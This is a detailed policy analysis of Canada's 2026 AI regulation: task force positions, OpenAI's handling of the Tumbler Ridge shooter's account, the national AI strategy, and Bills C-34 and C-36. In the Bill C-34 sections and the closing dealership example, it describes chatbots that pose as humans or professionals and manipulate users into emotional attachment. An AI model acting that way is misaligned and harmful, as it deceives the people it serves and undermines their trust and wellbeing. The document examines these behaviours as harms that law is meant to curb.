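In *Canada's AI task force is split on how to deal with the tech's risks*, Hemmadi (2026) compared the members' memos for the business news site The Logic. Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for fast-growing technology companies, opposed sweeping regulation. He argued that Canada was too late to influence the most advanced models and too early to deal with applications that might emerge later. He also argued that a long legislative process would create legal uncertainty for companies. AIDA supports this last point, because companies spent two and a half years preparing for a law that never passed. The argument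 about timing is weaker. Some models will always be on the market already, and some uses will always be unforeseen, so it could justify waiting indefinitely.

Daniel Debow, chair of the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted the government to apply existing privacy and security laws to AI and avoid new regulations that could "stifle AI adoption". If it had to regulate, he wanted "clear and lightweight" rules within six months. That would have been fast for legislation, because AIDA took ten months just to pass second reading.

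Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, also started from existing laws, but proposed a new federal unit to coordinate policy and help departments write rules for their own sectors. She suggested that the government first agree on a "taxonomy of risks", limited to observable, measurable risks that cause material harm. The government could then issue guidelines on how developers and users should evaluate and report those risks.

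Other members preferred incentives. Olivier Blais, co-founder of the consultancy Moov AI, proposed a Canadian "trust label" for generative AI tools that are secure, explainable and under human control. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, and Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, suggested that the government favour suppliers that meet ethics and safety criteria.

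Several members wanted binding rules. Shelly Bruce, who used to run Canada's signals intelligence agency, said companies with large or widely used models should have to commission independent security assessments, record the components of their systems, and report critical incidents and near misses. Covent wanted a national system to track and investigate AI accidents, such as self-driving car crashes. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student at the University of Toronto, proposed banning some uses, such as real-time biometric surveillance, and requiring chatbots to remind children that they are not talking to a person.

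The Logic summarized the disagreement as industry groups against academics, which is broadly right but fits the argument over a general AI law better than the one over transparency. A former intelligence chief proposed the strictest reporting duty, and a former retail executive proposed tracking accidents. Making the government disclose its own use of AI through a public registry also had wide support. The Treasury Board Secretariat had recently launched a registry, though in February 2026 it was still only a spreadsheet.

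Taylor Owen, who founded the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, made one of the most detailed cases for legislation. He argued in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* that Canada could start by amending and reintroducing two bills from the previous Parliament, and he did not ask for a new AIDA. The bills were the Online Harms Act, which he wanted to extend to AI platforms, and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, the privacy part of Bill C-27. Reviving these bills would be faster than drafting a general AI law and would protect people while the government consulted on what else they needed.

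He argues that if technical improvements do not make AI trustworthy, or if the public does not believe they have, people need to be able to trust the institutions that oversee it. The amended Online Harms Act would therefore create a Digital Safety Commission with the power to demand data, audit algorithms and penalize companies. Independent researchers could get secure access to data on how people use consumer chatbots, and an ombudsperson would take complaints.

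Owen put most of the disclosure duties in the privacy act. Companies would have to label AI-generated content visibly and mark it with watermarks or metadata (information in the file about where it came from). They would also have to disclose their sources, including training data. A privacy act is a slightly odd place for some of these duties, because a fake video of a politician uses personal information but an AI-generated picture of a flooded street may not, even if it misleads as many people. Owen suggested that the online harms law could require disclosure of sources instead, if it covered AI systems. He also accepted that the two acts might eventually fall short and Canada might then need a separate AI law.

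### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. About ten days later, The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June, and reported that her messages had included references to gun violence.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's handling of the account in a letter to Solomon dated 26 February. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. They decided that she had broken the rules, and OpenAI closed the account. But they did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for a referral, so OpenAI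 did not contact the police. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account. The company found that account only after her name was released, and then passed it to the police.

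Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa on 24 February. He said afterwards that the ministers had expressed "disappointment that no substantial new safety measures were presented", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach. In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria several months earlier to cover users who might be dangerous even though they had not discussed a target, a method and a time. She said the company would have reported the account under the new criteria, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders.

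Solomon replied that the letter lacked a detailed plan. He said Canadians deserved "greater clarity about how human review decisions are made" and how companies apply their thresholds, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). On 4 March he spoke by video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Solomon, Altman agreed to report on the company's new systems for identifying high-risk users and to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* (2026) noted that an OpenAI spokesperson described other commitments from the call but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases. Solomon also said in his statement that the government was considering "new transparency expectations for AI systems operating in Canada".

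The case broadened the debate about transparency. AIDA's disclosure duties had mostly concerned the AI systems themselves. At Tumbler Ridge, the software flagged the account, but OpenAI's staff chose not to refer it to the police. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called this "fundamentally a human error". A technical description of ChatGPT would not have shown the government how staff made that choice. Ministers needed to know the company's threshold for referral, how reviewers applied it and how often they referred users to the police. Without this information, they could not tell whether the threshold was poor or the reviewers had misapplied it.

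AIDA would probably not have helped much even if it had been in force. Its incident rules dealt with harm that an AI system caused or might cause, whereas OpenAI's reviewers were assessing what a user might do. OpenAI had also not signed the Code, which does not ask companies to publish their criteria for contacting police.

Ministers still struggled to get the information after the shooting. Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to examine what OpenAI provided. On 10 April he said the institute had gained access to all of the company's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But by 30 April he was saying that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". Part of the negotiation concerned sensitive information about algorithms. "We don't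 understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold," he said in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The government was relying on OpenAI's cooperation to find out how the company had handled the case.

Opinions differed much more on whether the law should require companies to report users. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold above which all AI companies must report people who are planning violence, with consequences for companies that do not. Michael Geist, who later proposed an AI Transparency Act, warned that a low mandatory threshold could harm privacy. He compared chatbots to email, which few people would want Google to monitor and report on. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

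A duty to publish the threshold would be more modest than either a duty to report users or a ban on doing so. Users would know when a company might pass on their conversations, and the public could debate whether the threshold was right. But a very precise description could help a dangerous user stay below it. Publication alone might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Even a referral might not have, since that would have depended on what the messages contained and what the police did with them. As of early March, OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the government.

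Solomon kept to his earlier approach after the shooting. On 18 March he told a technology audience in Calgary that his job was sometimes to "get out of the way" of the AI industry and sometimes to help it along, according to Global News' *Federal government looking to support Canada's AI industry* (2026). He also promised a privacy bill and said Miller would handle online harms. At the end of April, the government had still not decided whether the online harms bill would cover chatbots. Solomon said that "hard cases make bad laws" and that he wanted to see OpenAI's information before regulating. British Columbia was exploring legal action against OpenAI, separately from lawsuits by families and residents of Tumbler Ridge.

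### What senators heard and recommended

On 5 May 2026, the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications questioned three ISED officials about AI. Senator Donna Dasko said she had first thought the government favoured innovation and light regulation, but that it now seemed more concerned with harms, and she asked which it was. Samir Chhabra, the director general responsible for ISED's marketplace policy, answered that the coming strategy would balance the two. Its first pillar was protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, and the other five covered subjects such as skills, adoption and sovereignty.

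Chhabra also gave the clearest official description so far of how Canada might regulate AI. The European Union had passed a single economy-wide AI law, while other countries had adapted the rules for each sector. He said Canada's approach was becoming "more akin to the United Kingdom's", with separate work on privacy, online harms and transport, but he left room for a "horizontal or overarching legislative framework" to fill gaps between existing laws. Transparency could well be such a gap, because a privacy law covers personal information and an online safety law covers certain services. Neither would necessarily require a company to disclose that it had used AI to rank job applicants or write an article.

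When Senator Farah Mohamed asked which principles guided the strategy, Chhabra mentioned skills, adoption, economic growth and protection. Mohamed said she had been hoping to hear about fairness, non-discrimination, transparency and explainability. Chhabra replied that fairness was a critical part of protecting Canadians. He did not address transparency, although the government promised to work on it a month later.

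Canadian publishers and other rights holders had filed about 16 lawsuits over the use of their work to train AI, and no Canadian court had yet ruled. According to Chhabra, most creators wanted the government to leave the Copyright Act alone while the courts decided, because they believed it already entitled them to seek licences. They also wanted more transparency about training data, without which an author may not know that a company used her book and can hardly enforce her rights against it.

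The European Union requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, but Chhabra said companies were struggling to make the summaries detailed enough to be useful. Some training methods also make it hard to identify individual books or articles. He did not think any country had found a model Canada could copy.

The committee's chair, David Wells, asked how Canada could protect its residents when the same AI services operate around the world. Chhabra said companies can adjust their safeguards to each country's rules. That answer somewhat weakens Solomon's June 2025 argument that Canada would be wasting its time by acting alone, at least for measures such as notices to users. Chhabra's point may apply less to watermarks, which are of limited use if other countries' software cannot read them.

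A second Senate committee, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, held six meetings on AI in 2026 before the first phase of its study ended on 8 May. It published an interim report after the government launched its strategy and introduced Bill C-34 in June. The committee went further than the officials, finding that low trust was one of the biggest barriers to wider and safer adoption. It cited a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI.

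The committee made seven recommendations, on subjects from AI literacy to the labour market. The fifth was that the government "urgently develop and implement a comprehensive legal framework" for AI. The framework would include testing before release, an independent regulator, and the precautionary principle, which generally means acting against serious risks before the evidence is conclusive. It would also incorporate and modernize existing laws, which partly matches the approach Chhabra described. But he had treated an overarching law as a possible way to fill gaps, whereas the senators wanted a comprehensive framework as soon as possible.

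None of the seven recommendations specifically calls for companies to label AI-generated content, identify chatbots or publish information about their systems. A regulator that tested systems before release would not necessarily tell the public what it learned. The government does not have to accept the recommendations, and the committee has until 31 December 2026 to submit its final report.

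## June 2026: the national AI strategy and its promise on transparency

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All in Toronto on 4 June 2026, seven months after the 2025 sprint closed. The strategy is not legislation and imposes no compliance obligations, but it will probably influence federal law, funding and procurement, as the law firm Fasken pointed out in *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026).

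The government's reasoning, in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. The strategy has six pillars:

1. protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy;
2. empowering Canadians, mainly through AI training and work experience;
3. getting businesses and the public service to use AI;
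4. building Canadian computing capacity, data platforms and research talent;
5. helping Canadian AI companies grow;
6. forming alliances with other countries.

The strategy's firmest targets are for adoption and jobs. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. It expects adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 and promises up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people by then. The 12% figure, which covers the year to mid-2025, was already out of date. Adoption had reached 19.2% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Statistics Canada data that ISED cited in the discussion paper, so it was rising quickly before the strategy could have had any effect.

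Sovereignty, in the strategy, means Canadian control over the computers, data and companies that AI depends on. The government promised a public supercomputer by 2031 and said it was finalizing partnerships for large data centres that could provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030. It also plans to buy stakes in some Canadian AI companies. The main new spending shows a similar emphasis:

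| Commitment | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Affordable computing for smaller businesses | $700 million |
| Growth fund for Canadian AI companies | $500 million |
| Regional programme for AI adoption and commercialization | $500 million |
| First "AI mission", on health | $200 million |
| Two health data platforms | $200 million |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | $130 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million |
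| Programme for creators who use AI | $50 million |
| Digital skills for children and teachers | $30 million |

This comes to about $2.36 billion, which fits the figure of more than $2.3 billion in BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem*. The AI Safety Institute gets about 2% of it. That share somewhat understates the strategy's emphasis on protecting people, because the government meant to do that mostly through new laws, which can cost companies a lot but cost the government little.

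Still, it is hard to see how the strategy makes security and safety "paramount", the word used in the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In Osman's *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (2026), Taylor Owen, who had argued for legislation while on the task force, said that in its details the strategy was "an AI adoption strategy". He noted that the government could specify its computing plans "to the dollar" but not its protections. Lucy Hargreaves is chief executive of Build Canada, whose chair had opposed new AI regulation, and she also thought the strategy was mainly about helping Canada use AI.

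The argument that trust leads to adoption has a weak point, at least for businesses. The government called low literacy and low trust the "binding constraints" on deeper use of AI, but it also cited a finding that 78% of businesses without AI do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. A labelling rule would do little to persuade a business that sees no use for AI.

### The first pillar, measure by measure

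The first pillar begins with legislation. The government promised online safety laws, a privacy law with a fundamental right to privacy, and protection of elections from AI-enabled misinformation. It also said it would continue reviewing the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own use of personal information. These promises created no duties by themselves, but the resulting legislation could, and Bills C-34 and C-36 were before Parliament within two weeks. The pillar's other measures do not depend on legislation and create no legal duties for companies.

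The Canadian AI Safety Institute's $50 million is for tracking emerging risks, doing technical research and carrying out "transparent evaluations of AI models". These evaluations could reveal problems that companies would rather hide. But the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a system, as Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, pointed out in Policy Options (2026). The strategy also does not promise it the power to demand access to a model. A larger budget would not have given the institute a right to see OpenAI's protocols after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

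The Canada Trusted AI Certification programme is supposed to help people identify trustworthy products. The strategy does not include the criteria, name an assessor or explain whether makers of certified products would have to disclose anything. Michael Geist, writing on launch day, described the programme as voluntary. Cofone noted that buyers learn nothing from such a label about products that do not carry it. If a school board is choosing between two tutoring chatbots and only one is certified, the other may be unsafe, or its maker may not have applied.

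Helen Hayes, who researches AI and digital rights, objected that the strategy promises every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents" without defining what makes an AI system trustworthy. The certificate could gain some force if the government bought only certified products. The government promised that the AI tools it buys will meet high standards for transparency, privacy and accountability, but did not link those standards to the certificate.

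The government also promised to renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme but gave no amount. The council represents Canada in international standards bodies and accredits the organizations that certify companies against AI standards. Its work could provide a technical basis for the certificate.

The strategy commits the government to "proactively work with" frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and with other countries against cyber and national security threats. Some of this work had already begun. Two days before the launch, Solomon said the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Federal government's new AI strategy will emphasize trust, minister says*. The access came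 through a programme called Project Glasswing. Such access could help Canada defend its systems, but the strategy does not require any company to provide it.

### One sentence on transparency

The 2026 consultation grew out of one sentence in the same list of measures. The government wrote that Canada "will work on AI transparency, including capabilities like watermarking of AI-generated content". Its stated aim was to help Canadians "better understand when they are interacting with" AI systems and AI-generated content.

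The government's promise on transparency is that it "will work", which is less definite than its wording elsewhere in the pillar, where it "will invest" in the institute, "will create" the certification programme and "will introduce" online safety laws. It did not choose an instrument, such as a law or a standard, set a deadline or budget, or make any minister, department or regulator responsible. Watermarking is only an example, and the government could have kept the promise by funding research on watermarks without requiring any company to use one.

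The previous government's 2023 amendments to AIDA were more specific and proposed duties on both subjects. CPA Ontario's *Canada's National AI Strategy* lists watermarking as a new proposal, but the Code had included it as a request to companies since 2023.

The sentence was also narrower than the consultation that followed. It covers AI-generated content and interactions with AI systems, two of the discussion paper's five areas. A passage just before it mentions "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents and system operations", which overlaps with the consultation's later questions about incidents and perhaps those about agents. But the government did not promise the public any information about how companies develop their systems or what data they use.

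In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist (2026) found this omission hard to understand. He thought the government was justified in rejecting a broad AI act like the European Union's, because few other countries had followed that model. But he considered transparency the most practical and widely supported basis for AI regulation. He wanted an AI Transparency Act that would cover where companies use AI, which works they train it on, and when governments and police demand information about users.

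The strategy also does not discuss whether a watermarking rule could apply to AI companies outside Canada, as Mondaq's *AI for All*, an analysis for Canadian businesses, points out. If it did not apply to them, Canadian firms might have to label their output while foreign competitors did not. Carney said at the launch that the work on watermarking would not upset the United States, where the largest AI companies operate.

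ISED therefore described the text accurately in July when it wrote that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes" of the work on transparency.

### The first critics and Solomon's answers

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the lack of clear timelines one of the strategy's biggest blind spots, according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. He also could not tell who in government was responsible for delivering the strategy. His criticism of the timelines fits the first pillar, where no measure has a date, but is too broad for the whole strategy, which sets dates for business adoption, jobs and the supercomputer.

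The opposition parties focused on protection. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, said the promised safety and security were "nowhere to be found in the documents", as reported in CP24's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026). Avi Lewis, the New Democratic Party leader, wanted a strong regulatory framework before the government rushed ahead. Sara Austin, founder of Children First Canada, said the government had "put the cart before the horse", because a law would take months to pass and an independent regulator would come even later. Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, disagreed, saying that good rules take time and the government was right not to panic.

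Blair Attard-Frost, who had criticized AIDA in 2023 and now taught at the University of Alberta, called the regulatory framework "mostly voluntary and opaque". In BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, Attard-Frost suggested that the government knew it had to regulate but was nervous about scaring investors away, and that this created uncertainty for businesses as well as citizens. That seems right for transparency, because a company cannot sensibly budget for a watermarking rule without knowing whether there will be one.

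The government had also published targets for new jobs without estimating how many jobs AI might eliminate. Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, had projected in January that AI and automation could initially eliminate 550,000 jobs by 2030. Officials neither accepted nor disputed this figure. ISED later told Global News that there was "currently little evidence of job losses in Canada due to AI adoption" and that the net effect was highly uncertain. The same uncertainty applies to the government's own estimate of 250,000 new jobs, which officials told reporters was based on a scenario of high AI adoption.

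Solomon called the plan a "pro-worker job strategy". He acknowledged that AI can be disruptive and emphasized investment in training. The unions wanted rules as well as training. Mark Hancock, president of the Canadian Union of Public Employees, warned that without rules workers would be "managed by algorithms no one can see or challenge". Bert Blundon, president of NUPGE, another public-sector union, said in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that the strategy lacked the strong legislation needed to protect people and the environment.

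The minister gave his main answer on safety on 16 June, the day after he tabled Bill C-36. He told Osman (2026), in *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit*, that he was "extremely confident" that this and three other bills would protect children, personal information and privacy. The other three dealt with social media and chatbots, election deepfakes and sexualized deepfakes. He also said the Code would remain, to encourage companies to develop a culture of responsibility.

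The bills supplied much of the detail that critics had found missing on 4 June. However, Martin-Bariteau estimated that the government would need at least 18 months to create the regulator after the online safety bill passed, and said nobody could enforce the rules until then. He added that Ottawa had still not explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves. Brent Arnold, chair of the Canadian Internet Society, made a similar point in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy*: "Instead of regulating AI, they're regulating digital spaces."

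In July, Solomon defended the government's decision to promote one particular technology. According to Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, he compared AI to rural broadband, public broadcasting and the pencils that governments once bought for schools, all of which he thought everyone should have. This is a reasonable argument for helping people use AI, but it offers less to people affected by others' use of it. For example, access to a chatbot does little for a job applicant who cannot find out how an employer's software ranked her.

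### A voluntary framework for data centres

On 3 September the government announced its Responsible Data Centre Development Principles, which cover the buildings and power supply behind AI. The government expects companies to bring lasting benefits to host communities, avoid passing electricity costs on to Canadians, limit water use and environmental harm, and be open about their projects. The Wire Report's *Feds announce principles for data centre development* (2026) reports that 23 companies back the principles.

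The federal data centre guidelines have no legal force, although W.Media's *Canada introduces national rules for data center development* (2026) calls them "rules". They lack binding definitions and penalties, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada's new data centre framework*. In CP24's *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback* (2026), one critic said that, as far as he could tell, a company that broke its commitments would face no federal consequences.

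Solomon replied that most of the issues fall under provincial or municipal jurisdiction, and that those governments could enforce the principles through their own approvals or agreements with operators. The Logic reported that the companies' disclosures would give local officials the data to do so. Voluntary disclosure to one level of government could then support binding decisions by another, but only if companies disclose enough, which the federal government cannot compel under the principles.

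OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed these principles, although none of them is on ISED's list of signatories to the Code. They may have had more reason to cooperate here, since a data centre needs local approval and electricity. The principles do not require them to disclose anything about the AI models that run in these centres.

### Progress by December 2026

Some of the strategy's other promises have also moved forward. The government launched its National AI Literacy Initiative in September. Post-secondary institutions could join a consortium and offer its course from 21 September, according to the Agassiz-Harrison Observer's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026), a reprinted government release. A version for the general public was due later in the year. Progress on the first pillar has been uneven:

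| Promise | Latest reported progress |
| --- | --- |
| Privacy and online safety laws | The government introduced Bills C-36 and C-34 in June. C-34 was before a Commons committee in early December. |
| Protecting elections from AI-enabled misinformation | Parliament had passed Bill C-25 by July. |
| Review of the Privacy Act | CPA Ontario expected results in winter 2026–27. |
| AI Safety Institute | In July, ISED described the $50 million investment as under way. |
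| Trusted AI Certification | ISED was still developing the programme in July. |
| AI standards funding | ISED was renewing it in July. |
| Work on transparency | ISED consulted the public from July to September. |

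## June 2026: the online safety and privacy bills

The government tabled the strategy's two main bills within eleven days of launching it. Marc Miller introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, and Evan Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June. Neither has become law. Each would require some companies to disclose information about AI, but only as part of a wider law on online safety or privacy. The law firm WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law* points out that Bill C-36 contains no equivalent of AIDA. Bill C-34 does not contain one either.

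### Which services and chatbots Bill C-34 covers

When it tabled Bill C-34, the Government of Canada (2026) argued that Canada has laws for responding to online harm but very few that require online services to prevent it. As tabled, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would put that duty mainly on social media services and chatbots. The bill defines a social media service as a website or app whose primary purpose is to let users communicate across provincial or national borders by sharing content. Pornography sites and live-streaming services count if they work this way. Cabinet could add other online services, but only after the regulator had studied them and found a significant risk of harm to children.

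To count as a chatbot service, an AI system must:

- communicate over the internet;
- be available through a website or app that is open to the public in Canada;
- converse in natural language, with adaptive, human-like responses;
- be capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship, an intimate relationship or therapy;
- generate responses that its developer or operator has not fully determined in advance.

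An assistant that only a company's employees can use fails the second condition, and a menu that plays back scripted answers fails the last. The relationship condition is harder to apply because it depends on what people could use the system for, even if the company built it for something else. ChatGPT would probably meet it, since people can return to it for companionship or advice on their feelings. Cabinet could exempt systems that exclusively serve a purpose set out in regulations, possibly including customer service bots.

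Most of the duties also depend on the size of the service. Cabinet would set a minimum number of users for each type of service, and could designate a smaller chatbot only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Because the bill does not specify these minimums, mid-sized companies cannot tell whether it would cover them, though the largest can safely assume that it would.

### The duty to act responsibly

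Social media companies would have to take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that users see harmful content. The bill defines seven types of harmful content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, incitement to violence and content that encourages children to harm themselves. To judge whether the measures are adequate, the regulator would consider how well they work, the size of the service and what the company can afford. A company would not automatically break the law if its measures missed one violent post. Companies would have stricter duties for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones. Once a user flagged such an image, the company would normally have 24 hours to block it in Canada or dismiss the flag as baseless.

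Chatbot companies would have a similar duty to reduce the risk that their systems communicate harmful content. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts, or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would also have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they could reach a person.

Under the bill, the regulator would issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about a dangerous user. The bill would not require companies to report these users to the police, although British Columbia's premier had wanted such a requirement after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Within three years of the provision taking effect, the minister would have to begin a review that ends with a recommendation on whether to make reporting compulsory.

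But companies would have to disclose more about how they make these decisions. Each would submit a "digital safety plan" to the regulator, including any criteria it uses for contacting police, how many times it did so and which forces it notified. In the spring of 2026, Solomon was still negotiating with OpenAI for this sort of information. Each company would also have to publish a version of its plan, but could leave out trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information. A company might argue that this exception covers its exact threshold for contacting police.

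The plans would also contain the company's assessment of its service's risks, evidence on whether its safeguards work, and summaries of its own research on harmful content and design features. Accredited research organizations could ask the regulator to order access to some of the underlying data. The plan requirement is the broadest transparency duty in Bill C-34, but it concerns safety measures. A chatbot company would not have to describe its training data or publish a general account of what its model can and cannot do.

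### Labels for synthetic content

Section 37 would require social media platforms to label some synthetic content. The bill defines this as an audio or visual representation, made by electronic or mechanical means, that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording. A realistic fake video of a burning town would qualify, even if someone made it with ordinary editing software. A cartoon of the same fire would not. An AI-written news story would also be excluded, because the definition leaves out text.

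A platform would have to label only content that meets criteria set in regulations, and only as far as is reasonable. The regulator would write those criteria, so the section would have no practical effect until it did. To decide what is reasonable, the regulator would consider how accurately a platform's measures identify synthetic content, how often they mislabel genuine recordings, whether detection is technically feasible, and the platform's size and resources. Under section 38, it could separately make regulations requiring specific labelling measures.

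The duty falls on the platforms that distribute synthetic content. The bill does not require the companies that make image, video and voice generators to mark their output. If a regulated chatbot produced a photorealistic picture for a user, its operator would have to reduce the risk of harmful content but would not have to add a watermark. The 2023 amendments to AIDA instead put the duty on the suppliers of AI systems.

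This omission could also weaken the duty on platforms. A platform can easily label an image if the generator left a reliable mark in the file. Without one, the platform has to guess from the image itself, and the harder that is, the more easily it can argue that labelling was not feasible. Michael Geist (2026) argues more broadly in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* that the labelling duty does not fully address the problem of identifying synthetic content that can mislead.

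Much of this content circulates outside social media. The duties do not apply to private messages on a platform, and a cloned voice on the telephone or a fake photograph on a shop's own website would not need a label either. Under a separate rule in the bill, if a platform had reasonable grounds to believe that bots had made certain kinds of harmful content more prominent, it would have to say so on a label.

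### Chatbots that pose as people

Section 53 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of several "harmful behaviours". One is posing as a human in a way likely to mislead a user, or otherwise being deceptive about being an AI system. Another is posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on. A chatbot that explained tenancy law without claiming to be a lawyer would not fall under that rule, even if the explanation was wrong.

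The section would require a company to take adequate measures against deception. Telling users at the start of each conversation that they are dealing with AI is an obvious measure, but the bill does not specify it. It is unclear whether a chatbot with a human name and a friendly photograph is already posing as a person if nobody asks what it is. The regulator could settle this by requiring a notice in regulations. The 2023 amendments to AIDA were clearer, since they would have required a prompt notice.

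The other listed behaviours are encouraging self-harm or violence, and using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may lead a user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. The regulator could add more.

### What Bill C-36 would require companies to explain

Bill C-36 is the government's third attempt in six years to replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA, after Bill C-11 of 2020 and Bill C-27 of 2022, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). It would govern how businesses handle information about identifiable people, including information the businesses infer.

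*Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines an "automated decision system" as any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, with techniques ranging from fixed rules to neural networks. A bank's simple credit-scoring formula would count, even if an employee made the final decision. Section 63 would require an organization to explain any prediction, recommendation or decision by such a system that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the explanation would have to include the type of personal information used, its source and the principal factors behind the result. The person could also make written representations, and the firm says the section covers human review.

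Suppose a bank's software recommends rejecting a loan. The applicant would have to ask for an explanation. She might then learn that the bank used her payment history, that the history came from a credit bureau, and that two missed payments counted most. She could then check whether the missed payments were really hers. WeirFoulds adds that organizations would have to describe their automated decision systems in general terms in their public privacy policies, but a rejected borrower may not think to look there.

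The threshold for an explanation is also higher. Gowling WLG notes that the earlier bill referred to a "significant impact", whereas this one requires a "legal or similarly significant effect". A refused mortgage would presumably qualify. The regulator or the courts would have to decide less clear cases, such as a higher insurance quote or a suspended seller's account.

The bill would help few job applicants because it covers information about employees and applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks, airlines and railways. If a retailer's software ranked someone for a warehouse job, that person would probably have no right to an explanation under the bill. Ontario's rule on job postings covers most of the employers in the province that the bill leaves out, but it would not require the retailer to explain the ranking either.

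Companies could also use personal information for internal research and development without people's knowledge or consent, if they first removed the details that directly identify those people (section 21). This would probably allow a company to train an internal AI model on customer records without telling the customers.

### Deletion and surveillance pricing

Individuals could ask an organization in writing to dispose of their personal information, which the organization could do by deleting it or permanently anonymizing it. The bill sets no specific deadline for removal and allows organizations to argue that they should refuse a request, according to the National Post's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026).

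Solomon told reporters that the right to request deletion would cover deepfakes, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). A realistic fake video of a named person probably counts as information about an identifiable individual, but it may be harder to establish who has to delete it. The bill exempts individuals acting solely for personal purposes and organizations acting solely for journalistic, artistic or literary ones. It also holds an organization accountable for information that it decided to collect, and a platform might argue that its user made that decision. For sexual deepfakes on a large platform, the 24-hour rule in Bill C-34 would be more useful.

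The government also says the bill will let it deal with surveillance pricing, which means using personal data to set the price a particular customer is charged. Lethbridge News Now reported that the term does not appear in the bill. Solomon plans to rely on a general rule in section 12 that organizations may use personal information only in ways that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. One factor in judging what is appropriate is whether a person's loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

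Once the bill passes, Solomon intends to direct the new regulator to issue guidance on which pricing practices break this rule. Canadians could then file complaints based on the guidance, he said in The Canadian Press' *Ottawa's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). He rejected a simple ban because he did not want to penalize people who get discounts through rewards programmes. That concern is sensible, but loyalty cards are also one of the main ways shops learn what a customer will pay, so the guidance would have to distinguish rewards from prices set using the same data.

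The bill does limit the practice in another way, because its consent exceptions for routine business activities and legitimate interests do not apply when a company uses personal information to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. A shop that wanted to use browsing history to steer a customer towards a more expensive product would therefore generally need her consent. But she might not learn that her price was personalized. She could demand an explanation only if the price had a significant enough effect, and an extra two dollars for shampoo almost certainly would not meet that threshold.

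### One chatbot under both bills

Suppose a car dealership in Ontario has a chatbot called Mike on its website. Mike runs on another company's language model and tells customers it is a salesman. It asks a customer about her income, estimates what she can borrow and recommends whether the dealership should offer her financing.

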